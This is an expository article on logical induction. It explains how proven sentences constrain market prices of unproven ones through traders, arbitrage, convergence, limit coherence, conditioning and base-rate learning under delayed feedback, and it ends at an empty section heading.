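# How proven sentences shape the prices of unproven ones in logical induction

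## Sentences as shares, and what it means to exploit their prices

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them as proofs come in. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat each statement as a share that is worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and they read the share's price as a probability. They define prices as acceptable if no fast trading strategy can make unlimited profit from them at limited risk. One way to profit is to find prices that are inconsistent with each other, so a proof of one statement can move the prices of other, unproven statements. How quickly these effects arrive and how far they reach depends on the exact definition.

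### Doubt about a theorem

A person may be unsure what a computer will output because its input came from a coin toss they did not see. Looking at the coin removes that doubt, and Bayes' theorem governs how their beliefs should change. But a person can also know the program and its input completely and still be unsure of the output, for example when the program computes the 87,653rd digit of π and they have not done the calculation. More thinking ought to change their beliefs, even without a new observation. Garrabrant and colleagues call this second kind of doubt logical uncertainty.

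The laws of probability don't allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation, even one that nobody has done. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1+1=2" implies it, so anyone who is certain that 1+1=2 must be equally certain of φ before doing any calculation. If φ is false, its probability must be 0. Most people would give φ a probability of one in ten, which violates the laws in either case. The statistician I. J. Good had recognized this problem by 1950.

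*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives the general form of the difficulty. Probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, given the logical relations between the sentences. Yuan credits Haim Gaifman with the theorem that coherent probabilities that give the axioms probability 1 amount to a weighting over models, the mathematical structures in which those axioms hold. A theorem is true in every such model, so it gets probability 1 however long its proof is. A reasoner with these probabilities can still be unsure which model is the real one, and can learn a new axiom, but it cannot be unsure about a digit of π.

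The usual defence of these laws does not help either. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that someone who breaks them is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair but together guarantee a loss. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of the theory, repeats the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that a bookie can make such a book just by knowing one logical fact that the other party does not. Safety from every possible bookie therefore requires logical omniscience, which means knowing every logical consequence of what one believes.

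*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking, 2012; first published in 1967) considers a person who must bet money on a remote digit of π when computing it would cost more than the prize. Hacking proposed applying the rule about implications only once the person has established the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this a partial answer because it gives no guidance on what the probabilities should be before then. For example, if two claims assign different outputs to the same slow program, a reasoner bound only by finished proofs could hold both at 100 percent until somebody proved that they exclude each other.

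### The list, the prices and the plausible worlds

The formal setting starts with a deductive process, which is a computable list of proven sentences that grows day by day. The list on day n, called D_n, is finite, and sentences are never removed from it. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most n characters. In a less mechanical example from the 2016 paper, a community of mathematicians submits machine-checked proofs to an official database.

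A sentence is unresolved until the deductive process settles it, and resolved from then on. The Riemann hypothesis has gone from unresolved to resolved since the 2016 paper, which opens with it as an example of a conjecture with "quite a bit of evidence" and no proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line proof written for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Some sentences are never resolved because the theory can neither prove nor refute them, and these are called independent.

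A market runs alongside the list and, on each day n, gives every sentence φ a price P_n(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1. A computer program must be able to produce the whole sequence of prices. A price of 0.75 represents a probability of 75 percent. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to a large spreadsheet with one row for each sentence, where a reasoner fills in one column a day. They require explicit entries to separate what the reasoner has already concluded from what more work would reveal. For example, everyone knows that "1+1 is even" is true, but most people have to count when the sum has sixteen ones.

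Plausible worlds let us value a share before anyone knows whether its sentence is true. A plausible world on day n is an assignment of true or false to all sentences that obeys Boolean logic and agrees with everything in D_n. Boolean logic covers only "and", "or", "not" and similar connectives. A world that makes φ true must make "not φ" false, but "1+1=2", or any statement that begins "for every x", can count as a single unit with no inner structure. So "1+1=2" is false in some plausible worlds until D_n rules them out.

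That tolerance is deliberate, because a limited reasoner has no general way to tell whether an assignment is free of hidden contradictions, but it can easily check finitely many truth values against a finite list using Boolean rules. As the list grows, it permanently rules out some plausible worlds. If the list is complete for a theory such as Peano arithmetic, the worlds that are never ruled out are exactly those consistent with the theory. Hacking's idea of holding people only to the inferences they have finished still applies, but here it governs how to value a bet rather than which probabilities to allow.

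### Traders and exploitation

A trader in this theory is a strategy that fixes, for each day n, a rule for turning the prices up to and including day n into orders to buy and sell shares. An order to buy three shares of φ at 40 cents and sell two shares of ψ at 30 cents costs 60 cents, and is written as −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. Every order has a net value of zero at that day's prices, so a trader profits only if the list later shows that those prices were wrong.

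A simple trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which has the same truth value in every plausible world. If φ costs 50 cents and "not not φ" costs 60, the trader buys a tenth of a share of the first and sells a tenth of a share of the second. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, leaving a profit of one cent. The trader sizes its order in proportion to the price gap, so it would trade half as much if the gap were 5 cents.

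The central definition concerns a trader's fortunes over all days together. A trader exploits a market if the set of numbers

{ W(T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n) : n is any day, and W is any world plausible on day n }

is bounded below but not bounded above.

In this expression, T_i is the trader's orders on day i, including cash, with the actual prices filled in. The sum T_1 + … + T_n is everything the trader holds and owes after n days. W(…) is the value of that total if W is the true world. Each share is worth a dollar if W makes its sentence true and nothing otherwise, and shares sold count as debts. The braces collect these values for every day and every world still plausible on that day.

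"Bounded below" means that the trader's losses never exceed some fixed sum, perhaps a large one, on any day in any plausible world. "Not bounded above" means that the valuations eventually exceed any given number. This doesn't require a guaranteed profit. The holdings only need to reach ever larger values in some plausible world or other, provided the possible losses stay capped.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the definition with a market that prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, forever, and a trader that buys one share a day. Suppose the sentence enters the list on day 100 and nothing earlier settles it. After 99 purchases, the trader has spent $49.50. It has lost all of that in the plausible worlds where 1+1=2 is false, and is ahead by the same amount in the others. On day 100, the worlds where the sentence is false stop being plausible. The trader now holds 100 shares that cost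 $50 and are worth $100 in every plausible world. Its profit reaches $500 by day 1,000 and keeps growing by 50 cents a day forever. The worst valuation was a loss of $49.50, so the set of valuations has a lower bound but no upper bound.

From day 100 on, these shares are settled, meaning they have the same value in every plausible world and the holder's money is no longer at risk. The same strategy fails on an independent sentence because worlds in which that sentence is false always remain plausible, so the possible loss grows by 50 cents with each purchase, without limit.

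A market can also be wrong for any finite length of time without being exploitable, because the definition allows any finite loss. If the market had raised the price of "1+1=2" to a dollar on day 1,000 and kept it there, this trader's profit would have stopped growing at just under 500 dollars.

A trader can profit even from sentences that are never proved or disproved. Suppose the theory proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten of ψ at 30 cents each, for five dollars in all. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least ten dollars. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever. The proven sentence therefore puts pressure on the prices of φ and ψ, even though neither is ever proved.

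A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor. A trader is efficiently computable if a computer can work out its rule for day n in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Yuan describes the criterion as a weak version of the ban on Dutch books. It is weaker because it concerns only bookies with limited computing time, and because it lets even those bookies win money, as long as they cannot win without limit while their risk stays capped.

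### Why traders must react continuously

Sentences of arithmetic can describe computer programs, and a market is a computer program, so some sentences are about their own prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its market price is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and a share is worth a dollar, so buyers gain. Otherwise, χ is false and sellers gain. A trader that could buy whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell whenever it is not would trade at every price.

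Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring every order to be a continuous function of prices, so that a very small change in price can produce only a very small change in the order. They allow rules built from past and present prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maxima and a form of division that never divides by a number near zero. In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham gives the example of a bookie who would like to offer a bet in favour of a statement if its probability is above 60 percent, and against it otherwise. Under the continuity rule, the bookie must move gradually from one position to the other across a small interval around 60 percent. A trader in χ might buy a full share at 49 cents, sell a full share at 51, and scale the order evenly in between, trading nothing at exactly 50.

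At a price of exactly 50 cents χ is false, so a trader that could sell only at that price would make a sure profit. But a continuous trader that sells at 50 cents also sells at prices slightly below, where χ is true and the trader owes a dollar for each share sold. In effect, traders can respond to prices only with finite precision. If a continuous trader would buy at one price and sell at another, there is some price in between at which it does not trade, and the construction of a logical inductor depends on finding such prices.

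### Why traders have limited time

Continuity alone would not be enough if traders had unlimited computing time. The market is computable, so a trader with enough time could run the pricing program and learn the exact price of a self-referring sentence before placing an order. It could then place a fixed order to buy or sell one share, whatever the displayed price. The rule would allow this order because a constant function is continuous.

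Such a trader would gain at least 50 cents on each sentence of this kind and would never have more than 50 cents at risk, provided it waited for the list to settle one sentence before betting on the next. There is a new sentence for each day, so its total gains would have no limit. Every computable market can therefore be exploited by some computable trader. A market can still avoid being exploited by any polynomial-time trader, because its prices may take longer to compute than such a trader is allowed to run.

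Polynomial time is a convenient limit, but Garrabrant and colleagues do not insist on it. A tighter limit, such as a running time proportional to n², would allow faster markets whose prices reflect fewer patterns. Even under the limit, traders can bet on sentences that are hard to prove, because they only need time to write down their orders. For example, a trader can quickly write a claim about the output of a program that would run for centuries, and bet on it long before any proof could reach the list.

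Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some computable sequence of prices meets the criterion, meaning that no efficiently computable trader exploits it. So a computable logical inductor exists for any theory whose axioms a computer can list, including Peano arithmetic. Their proof gives an explicit algorithm, which assigns nonzero prices to only finitely many sentences on any one day.

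Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm so that a computer can run it and efficient traders cannot exploit it. These are only two of the seventeen properties of good reasoning that they collect from earlier writers, but ten more follow from them, including coherence of the prices in the limit. Speed is not among the ten, since the guarantees hold in the limit, or along sequences of sentences with poor bounds on how soon the prices become accurate. Its designers call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

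## How a proof changes the price of a related sentence

When the list proves or refutes one sentence, some combinations of other shares can have a known value even though each share's value is still uncertain. If the market price of such a combination is below that value, a trader can buy it every day and collect the difference at no risk. A logical inductor can keep these profits finite only by changing the prices of the unresolved sentences. Profiting from inconsistent prices is called arbitrage, and it is how information passes from resolved sentences to unresolved ones.

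### One true sentence out of three

Suppose the list has established that exactly one of the sentences A, B and C is true. They might state that a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on some input. Their prices are 50, 30 and 20 cents. One share of each costs a dollar in total, and the three shares together are worth a dollar in every plausible world, so a trader gains nothing by buying or selling all three.

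On day 100 the list refutes B. The worlds in which B is true are no longer plausible, and exactly one of A and C is true in each world that remains. A trader who now buys one share of A and one of C pays 70 cents for a pair that is worth one dollar in every plausible world. If the market leaves the old prices in place, the trader makes 30 cents a day by buying one pair each day. After a thousand days it is 300 dollars ahead without having risked any money.

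Either share alone would still be a gamble, but the trader is sure to profit from the pair, without having a view on which sentence is true or knowing what either one means. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if their algorithm is connected to a theorem prover and the sentences are numbered, it receives only a stream of statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". Most methods that combine expert advice require each expert to predict the world, whereas a trader can improve the prices just by betting against two inconsistent ones.

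The profit depends on both facts being in the list. If the list contained the fact that B is false but not the fact that one of the three is true, some plausible worlds would make all three false, and the pair could turn out to be worthless. The list doesn't need to contain "A or C", because that sentence follows from the two facts by Boolean logic, which all plausible worlds obey. When the connection between sentences depends on a longer argument, such as one about all whole numbers, the trader's money stays at risk until the list contains enough of that argument for the rest to follow by Boolean logic.

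After the price of B falls to zero, A and C together still cost 70 cents, so the prices of A, C, or both must rise by a total of 30 cents. They can also rise too far. If A rose to 70 cents and C to 50, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.20, owe exactly a dollar in every plausible world, and keep 20 cents.

The criterion rules out profits by every efficiently computable trader, including one whose program starts buying on day 101. The argument therefore doesn't require anyone to predict when the refutation will come or to identify that trader beforehand. The proofs of the main theorems also build the right numbers into the trader's program as constants.

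The criterion also limits how slowly the gap can close. Suppose the pair is 30/n cents too cheap on the nth day after the refutation, which is 30 cents on the first day, 15 on the second, and 10 on the third. The gap shrinks toward zero, but a trader who buys one pair a day still makes unlimited profit, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the gap instead halved every day, this trader would make only 60 cents in total, but another trader could double its order every day and make 30 cents each day, so its profit would also be unlimited. It can afford the growing orders because the pairs carry no risk. The criterion doesn't set a deadline, however, since the market may lose any finite amount before it corrects its prices.

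### Why prices settle down

By the Convergence theorem, a logical inductor's prices P_1(φ), P_2(φ), P_3(φ), … approach a limit, written P_∞(φ), for every sentence φ, whether or not the theory ever proves or refutes φ. The price of A therefore cannot move up and down forever after the refutation without approaching a single value.

If the price of some φ never settled, there would be a level p and a margin ε such that the price fell below p − ε infinitely often and rose above p + ε infinitely often. If p is 50 cents and ε is 10 cents, a trader can buy a share when the price is below 40 cents, sell it when the price is above 60, and repeat, making at least 20 cents each time. The trader doesn't need to forecast the swings, because it sees each day's price before it trades and can wait as long as necessary.

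This simple trader breaks the continuity rule because its order jumps at 40 cents and at 60. To fix this, the trader phases its orders in. It starts buying when the price drops below 45 cents and reaches its full order at 40, and it starts selling when the price rises above 55 cents and reaches its full order at 60.

A less obvious problem is that the price may stay low for many days in a row. A trader that bought a share on each of them might buy ten shares and sell them, then buy a hundred and sell them, then a thousand. It would profit from every batch, but the amount it could lose would grow without limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by keeping the trader's holding between zero and one share. If it enters day n with h shares, its order is

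(1 − h) · Low − h · High

where Low climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as the price falls from p − ε/2 to p − ε, and High climbs from 0 to 1 as the price rises from p + ε/2 to p + ε. The trader therefore never buys more than 1 − h shares or sells more than h.

To see that it makes unlimited profit, compare its trades with the same trades made at exactly p. At that price, the trader's cash would always equal −p times its current holding, so it would never be worse than −p. The real trades are better than this by at least ε/2 per share, because the trader buys only below p − ε/2 and sells only above p + ε/2. So

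cash after n days ≥ −p + (ε/2) × (all shares bought or sold so far).

Each time the price drops below p − ε, the trader buys until it holds one share, and each time the price rises above p + ε, it sells everything. By assumption both happen infinitely often, so its trading volume and its cash have no upper limit. Any share it still holds is worth at least zero, so the trader exploits the market, which cannot happen if the market is a logical inductor.

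The argument doesn't use the list of proven sentences. The trader profits by buying low and selling high, and it would have that cash in any world.

### Why the limits obey the laws of probability

Convergence makes it possible to ask whether the limits are consistent with each other. According to the Limit Coherence theorem, they are. The limits correspond to a single way of distributing weight over all the worlds consistent with the theory, and P_∞(φ) is the total weight of the worlds in which φ is true. By a result of Gaifman's, this follows once three laws hold for all sentences φ and ψ:

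- If the theory proves φ, then P_∞(φ) = 1.
- If the theory refutes φ, then P_∞(φ) = 0.
- If the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ).

Prices can break the last law in either direction, so Garrabrant and colleagues use four traders, one for each possible violation. Here ε is the size of the violation.

| The theory proves | Violation in the limit | The trader's order each day |
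|---|---|---|
| φ | P_∞(φ) < 1 − ε | Buy one share of φ |
| not φ | P_∞(φ) > ε | Sell one share of φ |
| not both φ and ψ | P_∞(φ or ψ) < P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ) − ε | Buy one share of "φ or ψ", sell one each of φ and ψ |
| not both φ and ψ | P_∞(φ or ψ) > P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ) + ε | Sell one share of "φ or ψ", buy one each of φ and ψ |

Each trader does nothing until some day s and then places the same order every day. Day s must be late enough that the list has settled the logical fact in the left-hand column and the daily prices show the violation from then on. The list eventually settles the fact if it is complete for the theory, and the prices eventually show the violation because, by Convergence, they approach their limits. After day s, every order gains more than ε in every plausible world, so by day n the trader is ahead by at least ε × (n − s). The size of the order doesn't depend on the price,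 so the order satisfies the continuity rule.

For example, suppose the list has established that φ and ψ cannot both be true, and the market prices them at 40 and 30 cents but prices "φ or ψ" at 60. The trader sells one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70 cents and buys one share of "φ or ψ" for 60. If one of the two is true, the trader owes a dollar on that share and is owed a dollar on "φ or ψ". If both are false, nobody owes anything. Either way, the trader keeps 10 cents.

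In their shorter 2017 account, Garrabrant and colleagues describe this proof as the standard Dutch book argument restated in terms of traders. This version does not require logical omniscience, because the market has to satisfy the laws of probability only in the limit.

The result for A, B and C follows from the three laws. The theory refutes B, so P_∞(B) = 0. It proves that A and C are not both true, so P_∞(A or C) = P_∞(A) + P_∞(C). It also proves "A or C", so P_∞(A or C) = 1. The limiting prices of A and C therefore sum to a dollar.

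Suppose mathematicians prove that one open conjecture, φ, implies another, ψ. The limiting price of ψ must then be at least as high as that of φ. If φ costs 60 cents and ψ costs 45, a trader can sell φ, buy ψ, and keep the 15-cent difference. The trader cannot lose, because no plausible world remains in which φ is true and ψ is false, and it gains another dollar if ψ is true and φ is false. A proof that the two conjectures are equivalent makes their prices converge to the same limit. Neither proof determines which price moves. The price of ψ could rise to 60 cents, the price of φ could fall to 45, or the two could meet in between.

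Coherence in the limit is a modest property on its own, and Garrabrant and colleagues note that an algorithm Abram Demski published in 2012 already had it. A market with this property can still set very poor prices along the way. Like a reasoner bound only by finished proofs, it could price two incompatible outputs of a slow program at a full dollar each until the program finished running, and only then correct the prices.

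### Profit from sentences that the theory never proves

The first two laws concern sentences that the theory proves or disproves. The third also applies to independent sentences, and the definition of exploitation matters most for these. In the earlier example, a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, when the theory proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither one alone.

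As long as "φ or ψ" does not follow from the list, some plausible worlds make both sentences false, and in those worlds the trader has lost the five dollars it paid. If it repeated the purchase every day, its possible loss would grow by five dollars a day. Once the list contains "φ or ψ", those worlds are ruled out, and the trader has gained at least five dollars on every purchase, including those made before the proof. All the possible losses disappear that day, even though the theory never settles any of the shares.

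Garrabrant and colleagues often describe the market as a person who must trade at the posted prices and must pay a dollar on each share of φ when the list proves φ. In that story, the holder of this portfolio would never be paid. They call the story illustrative but incomplete, because the definition counts what the holdings are worth in plausible worlds, even if no payment is ever made. If only payments counted, the proof of "φ or ψ" would not affect the two prices through this portfolio.

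A very simple reasoner could price every sentence at zero, search through all possible proofs, and raise a sentence's price to a dollar when it finds a proof. In the limit, it would price exactly the provable sentences at a dollar. But φ and ψ would stay at zero forever, even though at least one of them is true in every plausible world. A trader could exploit this by taking one share of each per day for nothing and gaining at least a dollar every time.

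In this case the constraint is an inequality, because the truth values of φ and ψ must add up to at least 1 but may add up to 2. In the limit, the prices of φ and ψ must sum to one dollar plus the price of "φ and ψ". If that limiting price is 15 cents, the two prices must sum to $1.15. If they start at 20 and 30 cents, at least one has to rise a long way, but the proof does not determine which. Other results about the prices of independent sentences depend on different traders, who buy when a price gets close to zero.

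### How A and C divide the 30 cents

The example of A, B and C has the same indeterminacy. After B is refuted, the prices of A and C must approach a total of one dollar, but many pairs of prices do that. The market could divide B's 30 cents in proportion to the old prices of A and C, which gives about 71 cents for A and 29 for C. It could give all 30 cents to A, making the prices 80 and 20, or all of it to C, making them 50 and 50. It could even raise C to 90 cents and cut A to 10.

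Arbitrage cannot decide between these. Suppose A costs a dollars and C costs 1 − a, and a trader buys x shares of A and y shares of C, where negative numbers stand for sales. Its gain is

(x − y)(1 − a) if A is true, and −(x − y)a if C is true.

If x and y are equal, both gains are zero. If they differ and a lies strictly between 0 and 1, one gain is positive and the other is negative. So an order at such a split either does nothing or is a bet on which sentence is true. The refutation of B fixes only the sum of the two prices.

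Further proofs can narrow the range. Let D be another unproven sentence, priced at 10 cents, and suppose the list establishes that C implies D. At 29 cents, C is now too expensive relative to D, because a trader can sell C, buy D, and keep at least 19 cents. One way for the market to remove this profit is to lower C to 10 cents, which requires A to rise to 90. Another is to raise D to 29 cents and leave A and C alone. In the second case, the refutation of B has helped change the price of D, which was not one of the original three sentences.

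Effects can pass along a chain of such links of any length. But each link constrains only how prices relate to each other, and the looser those relations are, the less a distant price needs to move. If D had already cost 40 cents, the market could have divided the 30 cents in proportion and left D's price unchanged. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sentence's price on any given day as the result of many constraints acting at once, some pushing it up and others pushing it down.

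Where the constraints don't fix the price, it depends on traders who take risks. Some bet on A and some on C, and in the algorithm, the way money shifts between traders after the refutation partly determines the split. If the list eventually settles A, one price goes to a dollar and the other to zero, so the split no longer matters. If the theory leaves A and C undecided, the split persists in the limit.

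### Prices that already assume the refutation

Probability theory has a standard answer to how A and C should divide the 30 cents. On learning that B is false, a reasoner should adopt the probabilities that it previously held conditional on B being false. A market has conditional prices too. Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of φ given ψ on day n as

P_n(φ | ψ) = P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ)

with a cap at 1. The cap is there because early prices can be badly incoherent. If "φ and ψ" cost 12 cents on day 17 and ψ alone cost one cent, the ratio would be 1,200 percent.

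Suppose the market prices A, B and C coherently before the refutation. The sentence "A and not B" then costs 50 cents, the same as A, because A already rules out B. "Not B" costs 70 cents. Given "not B", the price of A is therefore 50/70 of a dollar, or about 71 cents, and the price of C is about 29 cents, which are the proportional prices.

The Closure Under Conditioning theorem concerns a logical inductor whose prices are replaced each day with that day's prices given a sentence ψ. The new sequence of prices is a logical inductor over the original theory with ψ added as an axiom. The same holds if one adds a new axiom every day from an efficiently computable sequence. For instance, conditioning a logical inductor over a theory with no axioms on the axioms of Peano arithmetic gives a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic.

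The proof uses a conditional contract, a bet that has an effect only if ψ is true. In the example, a trader buys one share of "A and not B" for 50 cents and sells five-sevenths of a share of "not B", also for 50 cents, so the contract costs nothing. If B is true, both parts are worthless and the trader neither gains nor loses. If B is false, the trader owes 71 cents and receives a dollar if A is true, just as if it had bought A for 71 cents at prices conditional on B being false. So if some trader could exploit the conditional prices, another could copy its orders as conditional contracts and exploit the original prices, but no trader can exploit the original prices.

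The ratio is undefined when the price of ψ is zero, but if ψ is consistent with the theory, its price stays above some positive level on all but finitely many days. The cap can also make the contract more expensive than the conditional price it imitates. When this happens, the copying trader quickly stops buying. It misses no profit, because the original trader would be paying a full dollar for a share that can never be worth more. The adjustment costs at most one dollar in total.

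The theorem concerns conditional prices computed afresh each day, so it does not imply that A must move to 71 cents after B is refuted. Once the list has refuted B, the price of "not B" approaches a dollar, so the price of A given "not B" and the plain price of A approach each other. Neither of these later prices has to match the conditional price from day 99, when B was still undecided.

No theorem about a single sentence could require such a match. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one can change a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days and still have a logical inductor. Their example sets every price to zero on day 23. The result holds because any trader who exploits the altered market has a counterpart that exploits the original. The counterpart's program contains the altered prices for those days, and the two traders' fortunes never differ by more than a fixed amount.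 So one could change the prices on day 99 to make the conditional price of A 10 cents, or 95 cents, and leave every later price as it was. All these markets satisfy the criterion and have the same prices after the refutation, but their conditional prices before it differ.

A weaker link between earlier and later prices holds for sequences of sentences. Sentences can describe the market, so the market has prices for claims about its own future prices, and these give an expected future price. By the No Expected Net Update theorem, for an efficiently computable sequence of sentences, the gap between the nth sentence's price on day n and the price then expected for it on a chosen later day shrinks to zero as n grows.

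Suppose there is an endless sequence of triples like A, B and C, with the same three starting prices, and for each triple the market assigns a probability close to 1 to the list settling B, and nothing else relevant, by the later day. There is a 30 percent chance that B is true and A drops to zero, and a 70 percent chance that B is false and A moves to some new price. For the average to equal today's 50 cents, the expected new price has to be 0.50/0.70, which is again 71 cents. Far enough along the sequence, then, the market's forecast of A's price after B is refuted agrees with the conditional price. The forecast is an average, so for any particular triple the price of A after the refutation can still be 80 cents, or 50.

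## Base rates and feedback that arrives late

Until someone calculates a distant digit of π, the sensible price for the claim that it is a 7 is 10 cents, because about one digit in ten is a 7. In the limit, a logical inductor learns base rates like this by the day it first has to price each sentence, even if the answers arrive much later. Traders enforce the base rate by betting on it, but they must wait for old bets to settle before they can safely place many new ones. Late answers therefore slow them down and weaken some of the guarantees.

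### The digits of π at enormous positions

Garrabrant and colleagues use the sequence whose nth sentence is "the Ack(n, n)th decimal digit of π is a 7". Ack is the fast-growing Ackermann function. In its usual version, Ack(3, 3) is 61 and Ack(4, 4) is far too large to write out. Writing down the nth sentence takes only the definition of Ack and the number n, so the sequence is efficiently computable, even though computing the digit itself is infeasible for large n.

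*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (2015) posed a similar problem about the first digits of a sequence of huge numbers. The first number is 27, the second is about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. By Benford's law, a statistical regularity in leading digits, about 30 percent of such numbers should begin with a 1. An algorithm passes the test if its probabilities for "the first digit is a 1" converge to that figure. The 2015 algorithm passes, and it also finds the right probability for any similar sequence whose answers look like independent flips of a biased coin.

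For logical inductors, "looks like coin flips" has an exact definition. A weighting assigns each day n a number w_n between 0 and 1, and these numbers must add up to infinity. If they are all 0 or 1, the weighting picks out an infinite subsequence, and fractions allow for partial membership. The rule behind the weighting must be one that an efficient trader could use. Let t_i be 1 if the theory proves the ith sentence and 0 if it refutes it. A sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if

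(w_1·t_1 + … + w_n·t_n) / (w_1 + … + w_n) approaches p

for every such weighting. In other words, no efficient rule can pick out a subsequence that is true more often, or less often, than the rest.

If a sequence has this property, the price of its nth sentence on day n approaches p, by the Learning Pseudorandom Frequencies theorem. The theory must eventually settle every sentence in the sequence, but the theorem holds however long that takes.

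A sequence can have the right overall frequency of true sentences without being pseudorandom. If every even-numbered sentence is true and every odd-numbered one is false, half of them are true, but a simple rule picks out the true ones. The theorem then does not apply, and a price of 50 cents would be a mistake. For the digits of π, Garrabrant and colleagues assume that no efficient rule predicts the digits at Ackermann positions, and the 10-cent price depends on this. Each sentence keeps that price only until it is known to be true or false.

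### A trader with at most one unsettled share

To prove the theorem, suppose that the price of the nth sentence on day n falls below p − ε infinitely often. A trader can buy shares in these underpriced sentences, and if about a fraction p of the sentences turn out to be true, it gains at least ε per share on average. The hard part is keeping its possible losses bounded while it waits for the sentences to be proved or disproved.

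The trader does this by never holding more than one unsettled share in total. On day n it buys

(1 − U) · Low

shares of the nth sentence. U is the number of shares it holds in earlier sentences that may still be unsettled, and Low is the gradual switch from the convergence proof, which goes from 0 at p − ε/2 to 1 at p − ε.

Checking whether a share is settled can itself take too long, because it may require trying every combination of truth values that agrees with the list. So on day n the trader spends only n steps on each check, and treats the share as unsettled if the check doesn't finish. The trader may therefore wait longer than necessary, but it never exceeds its limit.

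The trader still buys infinitely many shares in total. If it didn't, there would be a day after which all its remaining purchases came to less than half a share. Eventually the list would settle everything the trader had bought before that day, and the checks would confirm this. From then on, U would be less than one half. The next time the price fell below p − ε, the trader would buy more than half a share, contradicting the limit on its remaining purchases.

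The amounts the trader buys therefore form a weighting of the kind in the definition, because they add up to infinity and come from an efficient, continuous rule. This means that the sequence is pseudorandom with respect to the trader's own purchases, so the cheap sentences cannot turn out to be mostly the false ones. If the trader has bought N shares by some sufficiently late day, at least (p − ε/4)·N of them are in sentences that the theory proves. At most one share is still unsettled, and in the worst plausible world it is worthless. The trader paid at most (p − ε/2)·N. In every plausible world, its holdings are therefore worth at least

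−1 + (ε/4)·N.

This grows without limit as N increases, so the trader exploits the market. If the price is too high infinitely often, a trader that sells does the same.

For example, suppose p is 10 percent and ε is 4 cents, so the price keeps dropping below 6 cents. The trader buys only below 8 cents, and in the long run at least 9 percent of its shares pay a dollar. It therefore makes an average of at least one cent per share in the long run, so it may need 100 shares to make up for the dollar that the formula sets aside for unsettled holdings. When p is 1, the same proof gives the Provability Induction theorem, which says that the market's prices for an efficiently computable sequence of theorems approach a dollar.

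### What waiting costs

Like the trader in the convergence proof, this one must limit its holdings, because even good investments can lead to unlimited debt. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that spends a dollar on each day n and gets two dollars back on day 4n. By day 1,000 it has spent $1,000, but only the first 250 investments have paid off, returning $500. Its debt is then $500 and keeps growing, reaching $1,000 by day 2,000.

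A trader that respects the limit avoids this problem by trading less, and long delays leave it almost idle. Suppose the nth sentence resolves on day 2^n, the price of each new sentence is too low, and the trader's checks finish at once. The trader buys its first share on day 1 and buys another each time the previous one resolves. The first share resolves on day 2, the second on day 4, the third on day 16, and the fourth on day 65,536. The fifth, bought that day, doesn't resolve until day 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits.

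If all the sentences are theorems priced at 90 cents, the trader has earned 40 cents on four shares after 65,536 days. If the base rate is 10 percent, the price is 6 cents, and the answers behave like independent draws, there is a 66 percent chance that all four sentences are false and the trader loses 24 cents. It also needs far more than four shares before the formula guarantees a profit.

But this trader isn't the best one available. In a footnote about a similar buy-and-wait trader for sequences of theorems, Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose it "for ease of proof, not for efficiency", and that a clever trader would exploit the market faster. Some of their other proofs use traders that divide their money into many small purchases, or that resell shares.

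Dividing the money reduces the role of luck. The limit of one unsettled share is also stricter than necessary when shares are cheap, because a share bought for 6 cents can lose only 6 cents. A trader prepared to lose a dollar could buy one share of each of the first sixteen sentences for 96 cents and have a stake in every sentence that resolves by day 65,536.

A trader can get the money back much earlier by reselling. If the price of a sentence rises from 6 cents to 10 a week after the purchase, the trader can sell for a profit of 4 cents and buy something else. But if every price stays at 6 cents until the answer arrives, the trader has to wait, and by day 65,536 there are only sixteen answers to learn from. On average, 1.6 of those sixteen sentences would be true at a base rate of 10 percent and about one at 6 percent, which is too small a difference to tell the rates apart reliably.

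Ordinary forecasting algorithms have the same difficulty, although their guarantees often come with explicit rates. Quanrud and Khashabi's *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* shows that two standard algorithms have regret of order √D, where D is the sum of the delays. Regret is how much more a forecaster loses in total than it would have lost with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If each of a million answers takes 100 rounds, √D is 10,000, which is small compared with a million rounds. If the nth answer takes about 2^n rounds, the first twenty delays sum to about two million, and √D is about 1,400. The bound is then useless, because a forecaster that can lose at most one point per round cannot lose more than twenty points in twenty rounds.

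### Calibration and bias

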